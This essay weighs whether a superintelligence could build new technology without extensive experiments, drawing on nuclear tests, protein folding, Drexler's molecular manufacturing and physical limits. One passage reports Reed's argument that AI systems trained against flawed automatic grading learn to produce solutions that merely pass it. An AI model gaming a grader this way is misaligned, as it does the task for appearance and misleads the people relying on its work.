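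The laboratory's plutonium bomb was more complicated, and its scientists did not trust calculation enough to use it without a test, which they held in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Six days earlier, they had estimated the most probable yield at 4,000 tons of TNT, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, though their estimates had been cautious from the start. The actual yield was about 20,000 tons. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that the physicist I. I. Rabi won the betting pool on the yield with 18,000 tons, which he took because he arrived late and it was the only number left.

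In the same summer, the same scientists were right to be confident about one design and underestimated the other by a factor of five. They were equally clever both times, but the designs differed in how complicated they were and how much the scientists had learned about each from earlier experiments.

Nine years later, some of the world's best physicists made a worse mistake. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says the device's designers predicted 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, because it used a new kind of fuel and they miscalculated. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the planned yield at 6 megatons, two-fifths of the actual yield. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen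 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The Bravo device exploded on the first attempt but did not work as specified, and people were hurt because the safety plans assumed a much smaller explosion. A simple tally of successes and failures would still count it as a success. A more capable designer might have doubted the calculated size of the explosion, but to correct it, the designer would have needed to know how the new fuel behaved, either from existing data or from a new measurement.

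### How reasoning saves experiments

The argument from engineering success does not require that a superintelligence could do without experiments. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. By analogy, a three-hour shopping trip might consist of two hours travelling by horse and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour.

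Experiments are the hour in the shop, and If Anyone Builds It lists six ways in which thinking can shorten it:

- noticing that earlier observations already contain the answer
- finding a faster test that is about as reliable
- running many quick, less reliable tests side by side
- testing many things at once and untangling the results afterwards
- building equipment that runs experiments faster
- building a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true, and skipping the test

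People already use all of these methods, and a better thinker could surely use them more. But only the first and last eliminate the need for an experiment, and both have weaknesses. Old observations help only if somebody recorded the right thing. A device designed to handle ten possibilities fails if the truth is one its designer didn't consider. Alison could have prepared for ten estimates of the ball's spin and still have missed because the track bent.

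The page's example of people working to remove a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods and equipment. The project took good thinking, but much of that went into better machines, and the biologists still read the DNA rather than deducing its sequence.

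General relativity is a stronger case. Albert Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and it accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before and Newton's theory could not explain. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that careful thinkers could have told from this that Einstein was right, well before Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington used the eclipse of May 29, 1919 to check that the Sun bends starlight as he predicted. On this view, scientists insist on fresh data partly because they are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat, and a better reasoner would need such data less.

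The page gives the wait for that test as eight years, which is right only if we count from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of light. That figure was half the correct one because his theory was unfinished. He corrected it in 1915 by reasoning alone, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports the argument. But one of the best physicists in history had stood by the wrong figure for four years, and anything an engineer had built in 1912 that depended on it would have failed.

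Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* reports that physicists generally think general relativity might have come much later without Einstein. If so, one unusual mind learned far more than its rivals from observations available to everyone. The essay also predicts that a million Einsteins working together would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. The real Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, without finding one. Planets are also unusually easy to reason about, because there are few of them, they move through nearly empty space, and by his time astronomers had tracked them for centuries.

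GPS satellites illustrate the last item on the list. Although physicists had confirmed Einstein's theory of relativity many times by then, the engineers designed the clocks to run with or without his correction. This was easy because there were only two possibilities, both already known.

### What practice is for

Ruthenis defends thinking more generally in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. A rule of thumb such as "start in the centre square at tic-tac-toe" means that someone with goal G in environment E does well to take action A. Anyone who fully understands E and G can work out A, so practice is useful only for learning about the environment. Ruthenis thinks people overrate practice because it is usually the easiest way to learn about an environment, and because human intuition is faster than human reasoning and can draw on more of the brain.

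This argument is hard to fault as logic, but it leaves out how much computation it takes to work out the answer. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero had to play millions of games against itself to learn to play well. Those games took place inside a computer, so they count as thinking, and a mind with more computing power could do more of it. But unlike AlphaZero, which was given the complete rules, engineers don't start with a full description of E.

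A commenter raised this objection, pointing out that the essay names no major engineering advance made without practical experience. Ruthenis answered that engineers could in principle learn all they need for a first rocket from small experiments, many of them without rockets, and that they build full-scale prototypes because that is usually cheaper. Small experiments are still a form of trial and error. But the record of first flights gives the answer some support, since developers with experience of other rockets failed much less often on new designs.

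Another commenter brought up pinball. Every machine has worn bumpers and slight dips in the table, and these affect where the ball goes. No mind could play expertly on a particular machine after seeing only a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show the dips. A person may need thousands of games to learn them. Someone with good sensors could roll the ball across the table in a few directions, strike each bumper at a few angles, and learn most of what the thousands of games would have taught. (The bounces also magnify tiny errors, which is a limit of a different kind.)

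Ruthenis accepted that the table has to be measured, which brought the two sides close to agreement. Both think better reasoning reduces the number of trials but can't supply facts that no available observation contains. They still disagree about how much the existing observations contain. Ruthenis thinks people have extracted only part of the information in them, especially about the laws of physics, which leave traces in every experiment ever run.

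A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that people also need so many trials because their reasoning is full of errors, so they have to keep checking it against the world. The product rule supports this, since a designer who makes fewer errors can go many more steps between checks.

Engineers run tests both to catch mistakes and to discover facts, and better reasoning affects the two differently. Suppose a project takes 100 tests, 60 to catch design mistakes and 40 to discover facts that nobody knew. A designer who makes a tenth as many mistakes might need only 6 tests to catch them, for a total of 46. A designer who makes no mistakes would still need the other 40, except for any that old observations can replace.

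The share of trials that are run to catch slips, rather than to learn new facts, must vary widely between fields. Programmers test ordinary software mostly to find slips, since people wrote the program and could in principle have foreseen what it would do. Drug developers run most of their trials to learn facts about the human body. If that is right, a more accurate thinker could avoid a much larger share of trials in software than in medicine. The need to learn these facts through trials may also be one reason drug developers' success rate did not rise while biology advanced.

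The same commenter suggests that a superintelligence could replace some of the fact-finding by combining many weak clues. If two theories start out equally likely and each clue is 10% more probable under one than under the other, a hundred independent clues favoring the same theory give odds of 1.1^100, or about 14,000 to 1. But clues from the same instruments or the same few laboratories tend to share errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated votes makes a hundred clues worth about nine independent ones, and the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1. Thinking more carefully about which clues share an error would make the estimate of the odds more accurate, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

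### Machines made of unfamiliar parts

An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board, send the drawings to a factory and have a good chance that the board works the first time. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* raises this case as an objection to its own thesis. It answers that the engineer uses chips whose behaviour other people have measured in detail, while nobody has a catalogue of well-measured parts for molecular machines. Similarly, in Cross and Vesely's estimates, engines that had flown on other rockets lowered the risk for a new rocket.

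This helps explain why people succeed on the first try fairly often when they combine familiar parts in familiar ways, and much less often when the parts are new. It also explains why measurement and reasoning are hard to separate in the historical record. Each generation of engineers reasons with tables that earlier generations filled in by testing things until they broke.

A commenter on the post quotes a similar observation about steel from *Radical Abundance*, a book by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing. Engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel, or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. They can then use that number to design as many bridges as they like. The need for experiments therefore grows much more with the number of new materials and parts than with the number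 of new machines. Designers can also do without precise numbers by making everything stronger than necessary, as bridge builders did long before they could calculate stresses.

On this view, the first molecular factory would need a great many measurements, though the hundredth might need few. The post doesn't rule out a superintelligence building one, but says the work would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how the prototypes failed. It adds that people could delay the work by years by withholding help. Its author expects this to change as robots and automated factories improve.

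The commenter who brought up pinball suggested that a superintelligence could reduce the number of measurements by building and measuring a library of small structures, then using them to predict the properties of many others. Biologists and computer scientists have already done something like this with proteins.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting that shape from the amino acid sequence was for decades one of the best-known unsolved problems in biology. Yudkowsky wrote in reply to the post on molecular machines that its reasoning would have led people in 2008 to conclude that even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict how proteins fold, and that some people told him so at the time. AlphaFold, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, has since predicted most natural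 protein structures well.

Experts at the time were more hopeful than this suggests. Dill, Ozkan and colleagues wrote in *The protein folding problem* (2007) that folding had "looked impossible" twenty years earlier but no longer seemed insurmountable. Public web servers could often predict the positions of atoms in small proteins, of up to about 90 amino acids, to within 2 to 6 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre, each roughly the width of an atom). In *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved*, Zhang and Skolnick had found a similar shape for each of 1,489 medium-sized proteins among those that biologists had already measured, even after excluding the protein's close relatives.

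The optimists of 2007 expected progress to come from data. Dill and colleagues noted that methods using databases of known structures were ahead of methods that used only physics. AlphaFold also relied on known structures. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* says that ambitious machine learning became possible because better laboratory techniques had enlarged the public archive of structures. Biologists had measured more than 180,000 structures since the mid-1950s, according to the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* estimates that measuring them again would cost about $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 each, and says that AlphaFold would not have been possible without them.

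AlphaFold also does worse where it has less to learn from. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* points out that the proteins it predicts poorly often belong to groups with few known relatives or with very variable sequences, such as antibodies. Critics in the forum discussion added that its predictions have low confidence in some regions of many proteins, especially long loops, and that it did not predict how proteins interact. DeepMind has since extended it to interactions, again by training on measured examples.

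Yudkowsky reasonably concludes that "I can't see how anyone could calculate this" is a poor reason to call something impossible, since systems much weaker than the ones he was writing about could predict protein structures. Ruthenis also concludes that the archive already contained the answer and people had failed to extract it. This seems right too, at least for the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. The first release of its database held more than 360,000 predicted structures, about twice as many as biologists had measured in over sixty years.

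The critics can fairly conclude that AlphaFold did not replace trial and error, because it learned from the results of an enormous amount of it. No comparable body of results exists for molecular machines unlike anything in biology. Ruthenis suspects that existing data may nearly determine how to design those machines as well, but AlphaFold is not evidence for this, because its accuracy falls as the relevant measurements become scarce. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) also describes how biologists still compare AlphaFold's predictions with new experiments, and how some laboratories use the predictions to finish their own measurements sooner.

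Yudkowsky's argument that designers can choose predictable parts is better than his argument about what sceptics would have said. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of proteins chosen for being unusually predictable. A designer can use just those proteins, while a biologist has to study the ones found in nature. Similarly, a designer who can't calculate how a complicated joint behaves can use a simpler one.

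Designers have the advantage of being able to choose predictable cases, which weakens any objection based on the average difficulty of a field. But they must judge which cases are predictable, and that judgment may be wrong. The predictable parts must also be good enough to make the whole machine. Simple joints are fine for a bookcase, but perhaps not for a jet engine. AlphaFold's success doesn't settle whether predictable proteins are enough for a molecular factory.

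### A supply of problems to practise on

The same disagreement returned in 2026 in a debate about how AI systems acquire skills. Many people expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly improve themselves inside a data centre until they are better than people at everything. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that they won't, because nobody can become good at a kind of problem without a source of such problems, and most sources are outside the data centre.

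Reed considers programming the exception because programs are text and the internet is full of them. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Training a system on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Improving sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example, doesn't solve this because there are no examples of the work to learn from.

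Reed argues that simulated practice doesn't solve the problem either, because the simulator needs a way to tell success from failure. He cites a programming test in which the people who maintain the programs would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading. A system that practised with such grading would learn to produce solutions that pass it. Reed calls the result a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

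Reed also argues that nobody can simulate what millions of customers in a market will prefer, because they reveal their preferences only when they choose. He traces this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek and compares it with his own experience of Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning before each game, but his plans are useless by about the fifth minute.

This part of the argument applies better to running a company than to building a bridge, because the strength of steel doesn't depend on anyone's preferences or actions. Reed's point about graders applies more easily to engineering, since an engineer's simulator can be wrong in the same way. His evidence comes from today's systems, though, and a superintelligence might need much less practice than they do. Reed does expect superintelligence to come, but through years of work in the ordinary economy.

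*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, answers this kind of objection, though its main text doesn't mention Reed. Forethought agrees that data shortages will slow progress. Early on, for example, AI systems will invent techniques that no human has written about, so they will have little data to learn from when they try to use them. But Forethought would be surprised if such problems made the period of rapid self-improvement more than twice as long.

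The main argument in Forethought's reply is that a learning method can work in areas where a system trained with it can't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind most language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, and people now use them for string theory. AI systems could therefore develop a very efficient learning method on digital tasks and then apply it to physical ones. Recording a thousand people in each job for four months would give such a method more than 300 years of experience per job.

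String theory is an awkward example, because physicists have worked on it for half a century and still can't confirm it by experiment. They were smart enough to develop the theory, but they can't find out whether it is true without the right measurements. The plan to record people at work has a similar gap. The recordings would teach an AI to do jobs that people already do, perhaps better than people do them, and would greatly increase its reliability and range in those jobs. But nobody can record three hundred years of people building a machine that doesn't exist. To build one, the AI would depend on its own experiments and on how well its knowledge of familiar work carries over.

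Both sides accept that some of those experiments will take time. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, contrasts the views of Reed and Tom Davidson of Forethought. They mostly agree that even a fully general AI would have to wait for experiments that can only run one after another. The article suggests that an AI might need sixty years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

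A clever researcher would look for a way to avoid waiting sixty years, such as a chemical in the blood that predicts how long people will live. Checking the prediction could take decades if researchers had to follow people until they died, but they might save that time by using stored blood samples from patients whose later history is known. However, a new drug could change the chemical without changing lifespan, and researchers couldn't rule that out with stored samples because none come from people who took the drug.

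## What does physical law show that a trend cannot?

The main alternative to extending a trend is to calculate, from well-tested physics, what people could build. In 1903, 54 years before the first satellite, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that a rocket with several stages, burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen, could reach orbit. He had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems, as the website Fourmilab points out. His main tool was the rocket equation:

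change in speed = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass before it burns its fuel and m₁ is its mass afterwards. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. With hydrogen and oxygen, v is about 4.4 km/s, so a single-stage rocket would have to weigh 8.5 times as much full as empty, which leaves little mass for the structure. With two stages, the mass has to fall by a factor of only 2.9 while each stage burns. If v had turned out a third lower, adding a third stage would have kept this factor at 2.9, so the conclusion didn't depend on knowing exactly how good the engines would be.

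No trend in 1903 suggested that a vehicle would reach orbit. The fastest vehicle that year, a German electric railcar, reached 210 km/h, less than a hundredth of orbital speed. The rocket equation showed that a rocket could reach orbital speed, but not when one would or how likely a first attempt was to succeed. When engineers began trying to reach orbit in the late 1950s, more than half of their attempts failed.

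Eric Drexler calls this method exploratory engineering. In his rocket example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), nobody in the early twentieth century could work metal well enough to build a large rocket, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of well-made aluminium structures. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, an ordinary engineer designs a product to make it, while an exploratory engineer designs one to learn what future factories could make.

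The method uses only mature physics and designs simple enough to calculate, with margins wide enough to absorb mistakes. It gives a lower bound, a claim that something at least this good can exist. The claim remains true if somebody later finds a better design.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo stresses that these claims are about what can happen, not what will. In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), he rules out wormholes because the theory behind them is too new, and dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting because they would require new science as well as new machines. But he argues that new discoveries shouldn't invalidate designs based on thoroughly tested theories. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, did not invalidate bridge designs based on Newton's.

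### All the world's books in a speck of dust

In a 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books ever written contain about 10^15 bits of information. He allowed 100 atoms for each bit, or 10^17 atoms in all, which would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch (0.127 mm) wide. He knew this was a safe allowance because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit.

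*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares Feynman's cube with a 2-terabyte microSD card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits, or 1/57 as many as the cube. It gives the width of the card's storage element as 0.6 mm, which makes the element's volume about 105 times that of the cube. Together, these figures mean that the card stores information about 6,000 times less densely than the cube, using the space of roughly 600,000 atoms per bit. If Anyone Builds It describes the gap as within three orders of magnitude, but on these figures it is nearly four. The true gap is probably wider, because a microSD card is 15 mm long and memory chips fill much of it.

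Sixty-seven years after the lecture, the memory people buy is still thousands of times less dense than Feynman showed it could be. He was right about the physics, since every living cell stores information more densely than his cube. In 2012 a Harvard team led by George Church stored a book in synthetic DNA. But DNA is slow and expensive to write and read, and Feynman's figure covered only how much space the information needs. A trend line for memory chips would have been more useful for planning next year's computer, but it would not have shown how much room for improvement was left.

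### A blood cell made of diamond

In 1998 Robert Freitas, who writes about medical uses of nanotechnology, published a design for an artificial red blood cell. Natural red cells carry oxygen bound to the protein haemoglobin. Freitas proposed a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum, a thousandth of a millimetre across, that would carry oxygen as compressed gas.

A thin-walled sphere bursts at a pressure of about 2σt/r, where σ is the strength of the material, t the thickness of the wall and r the radius. According to a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), the main technical book on molecular manufacturing, projects strengths above 5 × 10^10 pascals for large components built with atomic precision. At that strength, a sphere with a wall a tenth as thick as its radius bursts at about 10^10 pascals, or 100,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated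 that his vessel, an artificial red cell, would tolerate the same pressure. He designed it to be filled to only 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredfold margin, and calculated that it would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Someone with these artificial cells could hold their breath for about four hours.

The spheres would not burst even if their walls were fifty times weaker than Freitas calculated, but that margin covers only pressure. His design also requires the body to tolerate the spheres, and he assumed that it would because some medical implants already have diamond-like coatings. Proteins stick to most things that doctors put in the body, and stronger walls would not prevent that. The calculation also does not show how anyone would make trillions of flawless diamond spheres.

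Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It* that the first design for something so new and complicated is almost certain to run into trouble somewhere. They claim only that some replacement for red blood cells could carry hundreds of times more oxygen. This is much easier to defend than the claim that Freitas's design would work, but it is also much further from showing that a design would work on the first try.

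### When a cautious assumption stops being cautious

Suppose some removal men don't know what a piano weighs and assume 600 kg, more than any ordinary piano weighs. This is a safe assumption if they want to know whether their van can carry it. But if they want to know the shortest time anyone could take to get the piano upstairs, the same assumption gives too long a time.

Freitas made a mistake of this kind in a later paper about how quickly microscopic machines could copy themselves. Drexler had assumed in *Nanosystems* that a single hit of radiation would disable a machine. This was a cautious assumption for Drexler, who wanted to show that such machines were feasible even if fragile. Freitas adopted it, so most of the mass of his machines was radiation shielding, and heavier machines take longer to build. He then presented his result as the fastest possible rate of copying.

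*If Anyone Builds It* concedes in a footnote that the paper's assumption about radiation was false, so lighter machines could copy themselves faster. Other estimates in the paper were conservative in a different direction, so the result is neither a maximum nor a minimum. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the true limit could be over twenty times faster or about ten times slower.

An error in the estimated copying time also compounds. If a machine and its copies each make a new copy every hour, there are 1,024 machines after ten hours. If shielding makes each copy take ten times as long, there are only two machines after the same ten hours.

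In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler estimated how fast a molecular factory could work. A conveyor moving at 10 cm per second, with parts a nanometre apart, could carry out 100 million reactions per second. He reduced this to one million to allow for the rest of the machinery, and concluded that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. Assuming slower devices was cautious because he was claiming that the factory could be at least this fast. The factor of 100 allows for delay, but not for the possibility that the reactions don't work.

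Lower bounds can also be far below what is possible. Four years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed another kind of computer and found that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than the one in the book, though their analysis was less cautious than the book's. A robot arm that Drexler had sketched with millions of atoms needed only 2,596 in a later design. Both the original machines and the improvements are theoretical, based on calculations.

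### The dispute over molecular machines

Drexler has applied exploratory engineering mainly to atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would guide reactive molecules into place to build large products. The physicist Richard Jones is one of its best-informed critics. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he agrees that molecular machines are possible, because living cells are full of them. He also grants that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors or violations of physical law. But he doubts that scaled-down gears and bearings would behave as Drexler expects.

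Jones's first concern is that small things have a lot of surface for their size. If an engineer makes a gear a million times narrower, from a centimetre to 10 nanometres, and keeps its proportions, its surface area shrinks by a factor of 10^12 but its volume by 10^18. Forces between surfaces therefore matter much more relative to the gear's bulk, and parts that ought to slide may stick.

Jones also worries about Brownian motion, the random jostling that heat causes. At room temperature, a loose block of diamond 10 nanometres wide jitters at about 2 metres per second. A machine that places atoms has to hold its tools steady against this. If a tool's support has stiffness s, the typical distance that heat moves it in any one direction is

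x = √(kT/s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A support a hundred times softer would let the tool move by 0.2 nanometres, which is too much to choose reliably between neighbouring atoms.

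Drexler had considered this problem from the start. In a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler 2006), he argued that thermal vibrations in typical structures are small enough for tools to work with atomic precision. He also argued that machines could detect and correct their errors, as cells do when they copy DNA with about one mistake in 10^11 units. *Nanosystems* has whole chapters on thermal motion, damage and energy loss. Jones objects that Drexler's supporters seriously underestimate these effects, especially in machines that must work in ordinary surroundings instead of a very cold vacuum.

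Jones's other technical objection is that many vital components are "black boxes": Drexler describes what they must do without fully working out how. This is normal in early design. An engineer can leave a space for a pump in a drawing because somebody sells pumps. Leaving a component unspecified is riskier when nobody has ever made one, since a single impossible part can make a design unworkable even if everything else has a hundredfold margin.

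Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, made a similar point in the discussion below Jones's post. Every product of such a factory would depend on the same few chemical steps, so those steps have to work. Moriarty thought Drexler was right to concentrate on diamond, because its hydrogen-coated surface is one of the few orderly enough to modify one site at a time. But he expected similar problems with surface chemistry in every other material.

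Outside reviewers have not settled the dispute. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems would eventually reach. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though Open Philanthropy suspects the society's few pages on the subject addressed an earlier, looser version of the idea. Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the field, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus.

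The Academy's committee was not confident in the performance figures, even though the wide margins were supposed to make those figures trustworthy. Drexler later described the committee's assessment as favourable, which seems too generous.

### From possible to reachable

A machine is possible if physics allows it to exist and work. It is reachable from here if people can use today's tools to make better tools, and repeat this until they can make the machine. Evolution illustrates the difference. Wheels are simple and useful, but *If Anyone Builds It* counts only three cases in which freely rotating ones evolved, all of them molecular. Natural selection rarely produces anything that requires several changes at once. If an improvement needs five genes, and each occurs independently in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 has all five. An engineer, however, can spend years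 making parts that are useless until the last one is in place.

Which technologies are reachable therefore depends partly on who is looking for them, and this supports the argument from engineering success. A more capable mind could presumably plan across wider gaps than human engineers can, though it would still need tools at each stage.

Drexler's route to molecular factories begins in water, with machines that assemble themselves from proteins and other biological molecules. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, he described an early device that would work like a 3D printer with a resolution of about a nanometre. He acknowledged that it would be too soft to position small molecules accurately, since the formula for thermal motion gives larger displacements for softer structures. Its makers would use it to build stiffer machines, then gradually replace the water with mechanical conveyors.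 Jones doubts that anyone can get from soft machines to hard ones this way, and Drexler told his interviewers that he had not written much about the change from wet to dry systems.

An earlier part of the route, designing new proteins, has worked. In 1981 chemists could not predict how natural proteins fold, but Drexler argued that they could still learn to design new ones by choosing those that fold predictably. There are about 10^1300 possible proteins with 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, designers would have 10^600 to choose from. In 2003 a team led by the biochemist David Baker made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and in 2024 Baker received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Drexler had no trend of successful designs to extend in 1981, so this is a success for his method. However, it took 22 years, and the scientists relied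 on a large archive of measured proteins.

Drexler also told Open Philanthropy that soft machines are hard to design but fairly easy to make, while hard machines are simple to design but nobody can yet make them. If so, a superintelligence would have its greatest advantage near the start of the route, where design is the main difficulty. Better designs for diamond gears would be little use without a machine to make them, although a superintelligence might also find a shorter route to that machine.

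Robin Hanson accepts that physical law permits full molecular manufacturing, but in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* he objects that this "says little about how fast" people will get there. Drexler seemed to expect it to arrive suddenly, and the only argument Hanson could find for this was that the finished technology would work quickly. Hanson responds that jet aircraft can also circle the world quickly, but this hardly meant that the first country with any industry could take over the world.

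Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, in 1986, and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, those percentages leave 63 to 243 years. This forecast extrapolates a trend from a single rough estimate of progress that nobody has measured. One of his readers also objected that it assumes human minds do the work, and that progress would probably speed up if intelligent machines did much of it.

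Drexler's statements about timing are more cautious than Hanson's criticism suggests. Drexler has written that the path "will not be short" and that the main obstacles are institutional. In 2015 he did not expect molecular factories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised programme might build them in that time. But in 2006 he argued that they might come sooner than most people expected, because he saw them as similar to DNA technology and microelectronics, whose basic capabilities had grown more than a billionfold in fifty years. He was relying on a trend to argue that the machines might arrive early, although he used physics to argue that they could be built.

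### Limits on every designer

To prove that something is possible, a designer needs only one design that works. To prove that something is impossible, someone needs an argument that covers every design, including those that nobody has imagined. Physics has a few arguments of this kind. One of them, from the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824, concerns engines that turn heat into work. No such engine can convert more than a fraction

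1 − T_cold/T_hot

of its heat, where the temperatures are absolute. For steam at 600°C and surroundings at 25°C, the maximum is about 66%.

The steam engines of the early 1700s converted about 1% or less of their fuel's heat into work, while the best steam power stations now convert nearly half. Engineers have therefore improved the efficiency of steam power about fiftyfold, but Carnot's limit prevents them from improving it by more than another 40% or so at the temperatures these stations use. The historical trend doesn't show this limit. Designers can raise the limit with hotter steam, or avoid it with a fuel cell, which gets electricity from fuel without first turning the energy into heat.

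A physical limit can look stricter than it is when its conditions are overlooked. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, which is known as Landauer's limit. *Nanosystems* describes logic gates that lose less than 10^-21 joules each time they switch. This is consistent with the limit, which applies only to erasing information, because a computer can avoid most erasing if its steps are reversible.

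Other limits seem impossible to get around. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* predicts that nanotechnology will bring engineers closer to the limits set by natural law without changing them. It says nobody is likely to build a faster-than-light spacecraft or a cable twice as strong as diamond, though it acknowledges that scientists may be wrong about some limits.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a roughly constant factor in each unit of time, so predictions soon become useless. The research group AI Impacts uses pinball as an example, because every bounce off a round bumper magnifies any error in the ball's position. Suppose the error grows tenfold per bounce, and a prediction is useless once it is wrong by a centimetre. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict two bounces. If they measured it a thousand times more accurately,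 they could predict only five, and if they measured it to the width of an atom, eight.

Quantum mechanics makes it impossible to know both the ball's position and speed exactly. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty would grow to a centimetre after about 15 bounces. No mind could predict the game much further than that, because the information doesn't exist. The same growth of errors limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks.

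Drexler answers such objections by arguing that engineers don't have to predict everything, because they can confine what is unpredictable. Water in a pipe is often turbulent, and nobody can predict where a particular swirl will be ten seconds later. But the water stays in the pipe, and an engineer can predict the average flow well enough to supply a city. Much of that ability comes from experiments in the 1930s, when the German engineer Johann Nikuradse measured flow through pipes he had roughened with sand.

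Engineers can also correct errors before they grow. A pinball machine that measured the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudged it back on course after every bounce would keep it from straying much more than a millimetre. Similarly, an aircraft's autopilot can keep the wings level without predicting gusts.

Chaos is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of what a superintelligence could foresee than to forecasts of what it could build. It matters for building when a project depends on something the builder cannot confine or correct, such as the weather on a particular day next year.

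### The cost of calculation

A superintelligence could replace many experiments with simulations if it had enough computing power, but quantum systems can require an enormous amount. A complete description of n particles that each have two possible states takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 10^90 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A million times more computing power would make room for only 20 more particles in an exact simulation of this kind.

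Chemists use approximations instead. The method they usually treat as the standard of accuracy requires computation that grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a millionfold increase in computing power allows molecules about seven times larger. Faster methods require computation that grows as the third power, so the same increase allows molecules a hundred times larger. But in their basic form they leave out the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces, one of the forces that Jones worries about.

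These figures describe known methods, and a more capable intelligence might find better ones. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers must take exponentially long to simulate quantum systems. Quantum computers could simulate many such systems efficiently, though computer scientists suspect that even they would fail on the hardest problems about a material's lowest-energy state. Most of the limits people cite in computing are conjectures like these, which researchers believe mainly because nobody has found a way around them.

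*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two of these conjectures in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and under the 3SUM hypothesis no method could lower the exponent below 2. Under a similar hypothesis, finding the shortest route between every pair of n towns on a map takes about n³ steps. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal model at Anthropic produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. It lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

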